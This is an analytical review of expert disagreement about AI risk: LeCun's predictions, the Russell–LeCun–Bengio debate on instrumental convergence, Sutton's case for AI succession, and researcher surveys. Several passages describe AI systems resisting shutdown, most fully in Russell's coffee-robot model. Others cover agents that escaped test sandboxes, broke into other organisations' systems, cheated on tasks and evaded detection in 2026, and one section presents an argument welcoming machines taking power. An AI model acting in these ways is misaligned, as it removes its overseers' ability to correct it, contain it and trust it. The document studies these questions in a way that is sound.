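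Chollet replied that a brain cannot increase its intelligence by itself. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for certain problems and depends on a body, an environment and the accumulated tools and knowledge of a civilisation. In his view, a very clever person raised without human company would not achieve much, and most people with extremely high IQs do not change the world because their circumstances limit them more than their brains do.

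Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since each discovery helps researchers make the next. If self-improvement led to an explosion, scientific progress should be explosive. He argued that science advances at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and their computers keep getting faster. Each field exhausts its easier problems, and larger groups spend more effort keeping up with one another. He expected a self-improving AI to meet similar bottlenecks.

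Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Chollet within days. He argued, among other things, that a better brain can matter a great deal, since humans outperform chimpanzees at an enormous range of tasks even though both have specialised brains. It is also hard to measure scientific progress well enough to call it steady. Even if Chollet's argument is correct, it rules out only a sudden rise in machine intelligence. A machine could still reach human level gradually and go on to do harm.

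In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (November 2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His measure roughly divides the difficulty of the new situations a system can handle by the knowledge its designers built in plus the experience it needed. A designer can therefore use enough training data to bring a system to almost any level of skill without making it more intelligent.

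Amodei saw the start of something general in curves like the one for Baidu's speech recogniser. By Chollet's definition, however, the larger training runs produced more skill by using up to a hundred times as much experience, and the learning method was no more intelligent than before. That difference doesn't matter to an employer who only wants accurate transcripts, or to anyone worried about what a highly skilled machine might do. Chollet's definition is useful for forecasting how a system will cope with something new, but it does not show that skill gained from more experience is harmless or will stay narrow.

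To measure this, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, so practice on earlier puzzles should help little.

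In 2020, the winning program in a public contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump in ability, but noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. The model used a great deal of computation on each puzzle, while earlier GPT models had answered almost at once and done badly. His test had identified a real weakness in models improved only by adding size and data, but researchers removed much of it within about five years.

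### The predictions against the record

LeCun made many claims specific enough to check. The table gives their standing in early December 2026.

| Year | Claim | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Very large networks will have to learn mostly from unlabelled data | Right, and GPT models are the clearest example |
| 2016 | Most good ideas in AI will come from universities | Doubtful, since company laboratories produced most of the main results on scaling |
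| 2019 | Transformers lack a way to reason in repeated steps | Right about the need, which reasoning models later met |
| 2020 | Scaling up language models will not produce intelligent machines | Unsettled in general, but a poor guide to mathematics and software |
| 2024 | Language models can barely reason and certainly can't plan | Wrong about the systems companies built on them from late 2024 |
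| 2024 | Errors build up as a model writes, so long answers go wrong | Wrong as a practical limit |
| 2019–2026 | Machines need far more practice than people to master physical tasks | Mostly right |

The claim about errors assumes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens then stays right with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. If e is 1%, the probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun admitted that independence was "a very strong assumption", and it turned out to be the argument's weak point. A model can go back and correct a mistake, or run a program and fix it if it fails, so a wrong step need not ruin the rest of the answer.

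Results in mathematics are the hardest to reconcile with the limits that LeCun and others expected. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers. In early December, the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that Anthropic's model Claude had settled another famous question, about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by finding a five-page counterexample. No one had written these proofs before, so a model could not have copied them. In 2020, few people who accepted LeCun's comparison with aeroplanes would have expected such results from any successor to GPT-3.

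They are not a clean test of what he said, because the systems of 2026 do much more than predict text. Companies added reinforcement learning, gave models tools such as program interpreters, and let them compute for much longer before answering. The extra computation dealt with LeCun's 2019 worry about Transformers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it carries out about 96 steps in sequence for each token. But each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so writing out 1,000 tokens of reasoning allows up to 96,000 steps.

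LeCun can fairly say that scaling text prediction alone did not lead to these proofs. But he had said that the goal needed a completely different approach, and the additions were made to large networks that still begin by learning to predict text. The result resembles LeCun's cake analogy, with self-supervised learning as the base and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, although reinforcement learning turned out to have a much larger role than he had depicted. In 2022 he expected reinforcement learning to become obsolete, useless or easy once machines could learn good predictive models.

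LeCun has since made an exception for mathematics and software development. 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026) reports that he said at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that in other areas, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. According to a Chinese summary of the same day's remarks, 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), his reason is that programming and mathematics involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

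Automatic checking seems to explain better than predictability how a model found a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for over a century. Tests can show whether a program works, and proof-checking software can reject a faulty argument, so a model can learn from millions of attempts without a person judging each one. LeCun objected in 2016 that reinforcement learning needs too many trials. Trials in mathematics and software are quick and inexpensive, while trials on a road or in a kitchen are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. This explains his exception without contradicting his point about efficiency. The exception is still a large one, because AI researchers do much of their own work in software.

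His claims about the physical world have held up better. In 2024 he said that language models could pass the bar exam but that no machine could learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher in one attempt, as a ten-year-old can. He made almost the same comparison in Seoul. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reported him as saying that AI could now prove theorems but that robots still struggled with chores children do without training. He added that no company had built a car that could drive itself anywhere in all conditions. Two days later Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, according to 김's *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (2026). That success rate is too low for most factories or homes.

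The gap in practice time between machines and people has narrowed in games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a program whose median score across 26 Atari games was slightly above human level after two hours of play on each. Two years earlier, LeCun had quoted 80 hours for a machine and 15 minutes for a person. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and used it to plan, so its improvement supports his idea about how machines could learn faster. It also shows that he was describing the methods of 2019, not a permanent limit of neural networks.

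LeCun is now testing the larger idea at AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) puts the company's first round of investment at a reported $1 billion. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company is building world models with JEPA because LeCun thinks language models cannot reliably predict the consequences of actions. In late October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero published a study in which they say that a small, well-trained model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026). If the result holds more widely, it would show that size is a poor substitute for the right kind of training in some physical tasks, but not that language models have stopped improving at the tasks they are good at. Garrido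 proposed combining a world model with a separate system that chooses movements quickly, so even within AMI Labs a world model need not handle the whole task.

LeCun now has a financial interest in the limits view, since investors have paid for an alternative to language models. That interest cannot explain where the view came from, because he was arguing for predictive learning by 2015, when Facebook was getting excellent results from supervised image networks. He also knew about the progress, since his own lecture set out the falling error rates. The texts are consistent with a strong prior belief that intelligence starts with learning about the physical world. Someone with that belief could see each success with language as real progress on a different problem, while Amodei and Sutskever saw one method working in yet another area. LeCun's exception for mathematics and software shows that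 evidence could change his mind about the limits of current methods, but it did not make him alarmed. Less than two weeks before the Seoul event, he had told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

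## Statements from the time: why some saw no special danger

LeCun's calm comes more from his trust in engineers than from his doubts about language models. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a 2025 session, he thought human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, probably from designs unlike today's language models. He also expected those machines to be safe by construction, and repeated his comparison with aircraft. Someone who shared his forecast but trusted the engineers less could well be alarmed.

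LeCun had been giving similar reasons for almost a decade. He stated them in a Facebook post in February 2016, in a September 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, and in the argument that broke out on Facebook when he shared the article. They come down to four premises:

1. Intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate.
2. Designers choose a machine's objectives and can include safeguards.
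3. Engineers find faults and fix them step by step, as they do with other technologies.
4. If a hostile machine did appear, a specialised defensive machine could beat it.

LeCun could be wrong about one of these premises and things might still go well, as long as the others did not fail for the same reason. A machine with no wish to dominate needs fewer safeguards, and one with good safeguards doesn't need another machine to stop it.

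### The 2016 post

LeCun wrote in a post that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and, if it was possible at all, decades away. He argued that robots could take over the world only if their builders made many stupid engineering mistakes and had no regard for safety. He compared this to building a car with no brakes, no seat belts and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted the post and answered it in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016).

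LeCun's argument, like Carlsmith's, multiplies probabilities, but its conclusion is reassuring. He gave no numbers, so as an example, suppose a catastrophe takes five separate mistakes and a project has a 10% chance of making each one. If the mistakes are independent, one project in 100,000 makes all five. But mistakes often share a cause, such as a race to release a product. Suppose one project in ten is so rushed that it has a 50% chance of making each mistake, while the others are careful enough to keep the average at 10%. Then about one project in 320 makes all five. LeCun did not discuss whether the mistakes might share a cause.

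Muehlhauser agreed with LeCun about the timing and said that worried people had been saying the same thing all along, but he objected to LeCun's description of the danger. LeCun had written that a takeover would need a machine "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", but Muehlhauser did not know of anyone who was worried about malevolence. The worry was about instrumental convergence, in which any harm is incidental. If that argument is right, one incomplete objective in a powerful enough machine could cause a catastrophe without a long series of stupid mistakes.

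### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun argued in their 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in our primate ancestors. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and said that intelligence does not supply the goal. They also argued that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI never went through.

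Zador and LeCun used examples of other intelligent animals to argue that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone, but males of both species fight over mates.

That is a good answer to anyone who expects a clever machine to be ambitious in the way some people are. But natural selection may not be the only thing that makes a creature or machine protect itself. In a Facebook exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Elliot Olds, commenting on LeCun's post, described an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. He wrote that it would resist being shut down because a shutdown would interfere with its goal.

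Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said the point was mathematical and that anyone could check it in a toy Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards. In Russell's version, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, but the robot can press a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is p, the robot can expect

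1 − p if it leaves the button alone, and 1 if it presses it.

Pressing is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

Zador asked who had decided that pressing the button was the best solution. He argued that people may retaliate if the robot is not all-powerful, and that if it is, it has endless gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural choice. The same model can include retaliation. If pressing the button fails with probability r because people fight back, the robot's expected reward is 1 − r, so it should press only when r is smaller than p.

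Russell's result therefore depends on leaving out retaliation. But r should fall as machines become more capable, so the threat of retaliation restrains weak machines better than strong ones. Russell also replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes people want to avoid, even if it harms no one in the process.

LeCun pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off then. This argument holds for a task that ends, but not for Olds's stock trader, which can always make more money. LeCun also thought that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones, since orangutans would otherwise try to dominate one another more. In Russell's model, instrumental goals are not weaker, because the robot does whatever gives the highest expected reward. Real machines may not resemble that model,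 so the toy example shows that the danger is possible but not that it is common.

### Choosing the objective

LeCun's main answer was that designers would never give a machine such a bare objective. He agreed that cars without brakes would kill people, then asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" In the coffee example, a brake could be a penalty c for switching off the human. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − c, so the robot won't press it if c is greater than p.

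Thinking of everything that needs a penalty is harder. In his reply to the 2016 post, Muehlhauser quoted Russell's point that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Suppose a controller divides 100 litres of water between a factory and a village, and its objective counts only the factory's output. It gives the factory all 100 litres, even if the last one adds almost nothing. The designer can add the village to the objective, but then has to remember the river, the farms downstream and next summer's supply.

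In the Facebook debate, Russell said researchers already built machines with objectives they treated as fixed and known. Richard Mallah added that there were too many exceptions to write in one by one, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before making it safe enough. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a coffee robot without teaching it that coffee is not worth a life. She called matching a machine's values to ours an unsolved research problem, but was more optimistic about it than Russell.

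Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts without allowing the owner to intervene, the expected value is 2. If the owner knows whether the action is good and can stop a bad one, the expected value is 6, because the losses disappear, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch working. This depends on the owner judging correctly and the robot staying unsure, but it gives the robot a reason to accept correction, which the coffee robot lacked.

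LeCun proposed making part of a machine's objective trainable, so that its handlers could teach it to behave, much as parents teach children. He expected this to be far easier than controlling people or companies, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Bengio agreed that this gave them much more control. But by Russell's argument, a machine with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to prevent the change, since it might fetch less coffee under a new objective. LeCun did not say how to remove that reason, but he doubted that anyone would inadvertently build a machine that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

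### Finding faults and fixing them

LeCun expected AI designers to make some mistakes at first, and wrote that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He suggested that he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the effects of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear.

LeCun gave the example of Facebook, his employer, which had stopped choosing content to maximise clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his own point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that was not especially intelligent but was very powerful, reaching billions of people for hours a day. LeCun called the story unremarkable, since the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

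Both had a point, since the case is evidence that competent people choose bad objectives for powerful systems and that they can change them later. It is weak evidence that they will always have time to do so. As a senior Facebook employee, LeCun had a reason to view the company's corrections favourably, though he had already used the comparison with cars in 2016, when discussing engineering in general.

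He went further when he wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that many people regard climate change as an existential threat, though nobody designed it to be one. People created corporations to make a profit, and fossil-fuel companies kept pursuing it for decades after they had begun planning for global warming. Climate change is a useful counterexample, but it developed over decades in which people could have acted, and the difficulty was getting them to act.

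Bengio worried most about having too little time to correct mistakes. When only people with little power made mistakes, the damage was limited and local. More powerful companies, governments and machines can exploit gaps in their objectives more easily and do more damage in the process, which leaves less time to react. Engineers can learn from a terrible accident such as a plane losing a wing, but nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone.

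Bengio also suggested that the two sides might disagree less about the odds than about which odds were acceptable. He guessed that LeCun and Zador, neither of whom had given a figure, would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not. Among eight billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths. An engineer used to fixing problems later might consider 99.9% a success, while someone thinking about the remaining 0.1% would want to start work at once.

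Bengio was somewhere in between at that time. He thought such machines were not coming soon and that it was reasonable to hope for a solution, but that it was not too early to start looking for one. He also thought that even if safeguards existed, someone greedy for power might leave them out. Zador and LeCun shared part of that concern. They wrote that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and they warned of lost jobs, greater inequality and "unknown unknowns". They thought that worrying about a takeover by machines distracted from these risks.

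### A machine to stop the machine

In 2016 LeCun wrote that if someone built a hostile general AI, others could build a narrow one solely to destroy it. With the same computing resources, he argued, the narrow machine would win because the hostile one would have to put some of its effort into taking over the world. He had labelled the whole post as not really serious, and Muehlhauser took the label to refer to this idea and did not respond to the argument. But LeCun repeated it in 2019 without such a label, writing that a specialised machine "will win every time" if the two have similar resources.

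His evidence was that narrow systems were already better than people at their own tasks, and that a $30 toy could beat most people at chess. The evidence from later Go programs is mixed. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built only for Go, lost to AlphaZero, which used a single method to learn Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. But each copy of AlphaZero trained on only one game, so the result shows a general method beating a specialised one, not a general player beating a specialist. A defensive AI could also use general methods.

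A more serious gap in LeCun's claim is that it assumes the attacker and defender have similar resources. The defender has to exist, notice the attack and have enough computing power before the hostile machine gets too far ahead. LeCun also said that a virus can kill a person despite being infinitely less intelligent. He meant that even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, but his example also shows that an attacker can win without being more intelligent.

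Zador had suggested armed protector robots, an idea Russell found "frankly terrifying". Bengio understood the objection to be that the protectors would have weapons and could themselves have badly chosen objectives. LeCun replied that they would be more like police than soldiers and would have authority only over other machines.

When Bengio worried that very capable machines might defeat our attempts to give them good objectives, LeCun answered that equally capable machines could set the objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who had helped invent the method, replied that if the discriminator stops learning, the other network settles on a single kind of output that gets past it. He also said that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased.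 An AI supervisor might therefore work only while it kept learning about the machine it supervised. Bengio did not think the plan was hopeless, but he thought it would take much more research.

### Whether and how often

A later criticism of the debate is that both sides argued about whether a machine would seek power when they should have asked how likely it was to do so. That probability depends on the machine's surroundings and on the objectives its designers are likely to give it. Russell had one example in which disabling the human was the machine's best choice, and Zador thought such cases were extremely rare, but neither had a way to count them.

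Researchers could have disagreed about how likely a machine's objective is to favour staying on. Suppose a machine can end in only one state if people switch it off, but can reach any of nine others if it stays on. If its objective is equally likely to favour any of the ten, staying on is best 90% of the time, which is roughly the intuition behind instrumental convergence. But designers do not choose objectives at random. If they succeed in making the machine prefer to stop when told in 95% of cases, and the other 5% are effectively random, staying on is best in only 4.5% of cases.

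On these assumptions, LeCun and Russell could accept the same mathematics and still disagree about the 95%. They would also have to ask whether training produces machines that behave as the mathematics of an ideal agent predicts. In 2019 LeCun thought it was too early to ask this. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. He said they would be "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had at least the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine.

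### Sutton and succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expects machines to gain power and does not think that is bad. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research was that general methods that make use of computation work best, "by a large margin". Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers had mostly worked as if the amount available would stay fixed, which encouraged them to build in human knowledge. Many people who believe in scaling cite the essay, although Sutton thinks that future AI will learn mainly from its own experience, not from human data.

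In September 2025 he gave Patel a four-part argument that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He said that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and that people do not agree on how the world should be run; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; that they will not stop at the human level; and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. The last point is close to what alarmed researchers expect, and Patel said he agreed with all four.

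Sutton said people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, or be horrified because they are not human. He thought the rise of AI was, from the universe's point of view, a great transition from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that designers understand and can alter. Patel objected that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. He added that someone in Russia in the early 1900s might have wanted change and still wanted to know what kind before supporting a revolution.

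Sutton replied that most people have little influence over events anyway, and that he was open to change because he thought the present situation was "pretty bad". He was wary of any species feeling entitled to control the long-term future. When Patel proposed giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. But he did say that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with calling succession inevitable, since people cannot meaningfully consent to something that will happen whatever they decide.

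Sutton is more cautious in some statements than in others. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. But NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that, at a talk in Singapore, he called the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good", and thought it would take several decades. In the abstract of a talk at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, he rejects "centralized control based on fear/safety" and recommends decentralised cooperation. According to *What is the future of AI alignment?*, a report from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, he warns against keeping AIs in an inferior position and suggests that they might eventually assert themselves as our successors.

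Sutton and someone like Russell disagree mainly about values, specifically whether a future that people no longer control can be a good one. Better evidence about scaling or about whether machines seek power would not settle this, because Sutton, like Hans Moravec, already expects machines to have power and welcomes the prospect. The disagreement is also partly factual, since Sutton says in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) that politics has helped to inflate public fear.

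### AI agents in 2026

By 2026, companies were using AI agents that could run programs and work over the internet on their own. That summer, some of these agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people had asked of them, and blamed poor oversight and "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

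Some critics of the companies agree with much of this. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented one of the incidents. She thinks talk of rogue machines benefits the company by making its product sound powerful and drawing attention away from the people responsible.

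But LeCun's explanation fits poorly with his earlier argument. In June 2023 he had said that people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, according to Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023). Three years later he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lacked a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If the companies building the most capable systems can't build a good sandbox, it is harder to rely on them to leave nothing important out of an objective. In his defence, nobody had given these agents unlimited power, the damage was limited, and the companies could learn from it, which is how he had always expected safety to improve.

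Bengio had given a different explanation three weeks before LeCun's interview appeared. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he wrote that the problem began with how companies train the models, so it was not just one of cybersecurity or corporate responsibility. In his account, reinforcement learning produces models that act as if they were pursuing goals, including some nobody has stated. Instrumental convergence then applies to these models, so Bengio expects such misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless companies change how they train them.

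The incidents do not fully confirm Bengio's explanation. He notes that people write a lot about survival and control, so a model may partly be imitating its training text. Such imitation would still be a safety problem, but it would not show that every kind of goal leads to power-seeking.

LeCun and Bengio may also be describing the same events in different terms. Bengio writes that agents escaped to cheat on tasks people had assigned them, and tried to avoid detection. The testers had asked the agents to succeed at the tasks, but not to escape. In that sense the agents did what they were asked, as LeCun says, but the request left out something that mattered. Russell had described the same problem in the passage Muehlhauser quoted in 2016: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Better sandboxes would have contained these agents, but would not have corrected what the agents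 were trying to do.

Like LeCun, Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, remains calm. He calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. Jordan says that many of the worried young people at AI companies are not really engineers and have never developed real products with proper discipline. That may be true of some of them, but it does not apply to Bengio, Hinton or Russell, and it does not address the argument about objectives.

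On 12 October LeCun repeated his case in Seoul. 박 reported him as saying that AI taking over the world was science fiction and that current systems were not intelligent enough to control humanity. He said developers could adjust language models to keep them from giving dangerous answers. He expected AI to improve gradually in many areas, so he thought no all-powerful machine could appear suddenly. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets.

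Two days earlier, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had compared current agents to "a car with defective brakes" in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). He wanted companies to withdraw the agents until they could fix them. LeCun had asked in 2019 why anyone would be stupid enough to build a car without brakes, and Marcus thought the companies had now done something close to that. Aviation regulators ground an aircraft with a dangerous fault until its maker fixes it, so LeCun's comparison with jets supports Marcus's demand at least as well as it supports a lack of concern.

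## Surveys of researchers and structured studies of their disagreement

Reporters often interview LeCun, Bengio and a few others because their opinions are strong and well known. Surveys can show how common each opinion was because they also reach researchers whom reporters rarely interview. Two large surveys date from 2016 and 2019, when the scaling trends were new.

### Machine learning authors in 2016

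In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace invited 1,634 researchers to take a survey. All had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 352 of them, or 21%, replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views on it would be no more likely than others to reply.

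The team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Respondents expected to wait decades even though 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% said the reverse.

Some respondents read an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument about machines that pursue badly chosen objectives. Of these, 11% said it did not identify a real problem, 19% said the problem was not important, and the other 70% thought it was at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only 8% thought it was more valuable.

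LeCun's calm was therefore common in 2016, but his main reason seems to have been a minority view. He rejected Russell's argument, while most respondents accepted that it described a real problem but left it for later. Their view was closer to Ng's, and to what Jeff Kaufman heard from machine learning researchers a year later.

The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Carlsmith later found a similar figure disturbing. A probability alone does not show whether someone is alarmed, because people differ in how much risk they will accept. Bengio suspected such a difference when he argued with LeCun in 2019.

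Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1), so the survey somewhat under-represents senior researchers like LeCun and Ng. This may not matter much, since neither citations nor seniority predicted when a person expected machines to surpass people. Forecasts did differ by the region where respondents took their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. All of them published at the same conferences, so different scaling results are unlikely to explain the 44-year gap.

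*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the second survey, from late 2019. By then Baidu had published its study of scaling in four fields, OpenAI had published *AI and Compute*, and GPT-2 had come out. Researchers new to the survey gave much the same answers as those of 2016. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The definitions differed slightly, but if the published scaling results had convinced the field that human-level AI was close, the date should have moved by more than a year.

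### After GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Grace's team repeated its survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. For the third round, the team extended its sample from two conferences to six leading conferences and journals and offered each participant $50 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Fifteen percent of the people they reached replied.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
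|---|---|---|---|
| Number of respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The forecast arrival date moved one year earlier between the first two rounds, when GPT-3 appeared, and 13 years earlier between the second and third, when ChatGPT appeared. The median estimate of the danger did not change, and the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Amodei had argued in 2017 that a faster arrival would mean a higher risk, but these figures show no sign that most researchers reasoned this way.

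Their view of the safety problem did change. In 2023, 54% called the problem Russell described very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. The share who thought it harder than other problems rose from 33% to 57%, and the share who wanted society to prioritize safety research more rose from 48% to 70%. Even so, respondents did not generally think working on Russell's problem was more valuable at the time than working on other things.

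Grace and colleagues also listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each one. Eighty-two percent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. Many researchers seem to have accepted one part of the argument about danger, Russell's point that objectives go wrong in surprising ways, but not another part, instrumental convergence.

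Most respondents had mixed views. Although 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the answers contradict one another. In 2023 one group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A second group gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely.

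Forecasts of timing also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the year in which the chance of machines surpassing people would reach a given level, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half estimated the chance by set dates, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. When the team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates were lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million.

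Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He argued that many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, responds to such criticism in its *FAQ* by saying that it tries several wordings, reports how much they matter, and compares respondents with people who did not reply. This is a good defence of the trends, because each survey asked nearly the same questions, but it is weaker support for the 5% figure itself.

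Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned aligning or controlling AI. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%. These results give a different impression from those of Grace's team, but the two are compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs, which seem certain to affect people soon.

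Being an expert in AI did not make respondents good at predicting its progress. In 2016 they expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop employee in about six years, and machines to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals in about 43. In 2023 respondents were still estimating when robots would be able to fold laundry that well. They also expected machines to take another 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, Anthropic's model Claude settled one long-standing problem, about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

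### Language researchers on scaling and catastrophe

None of these results shows whether the people who trusted scaling were the same people who feared AI. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked about both in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a May and June 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They analysed the answers of 327 people who had co-written at least two papers in the field's main publications in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Of the 327, 58% were in the United States, 73% worked at universities, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, so the sample was far from random.

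Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

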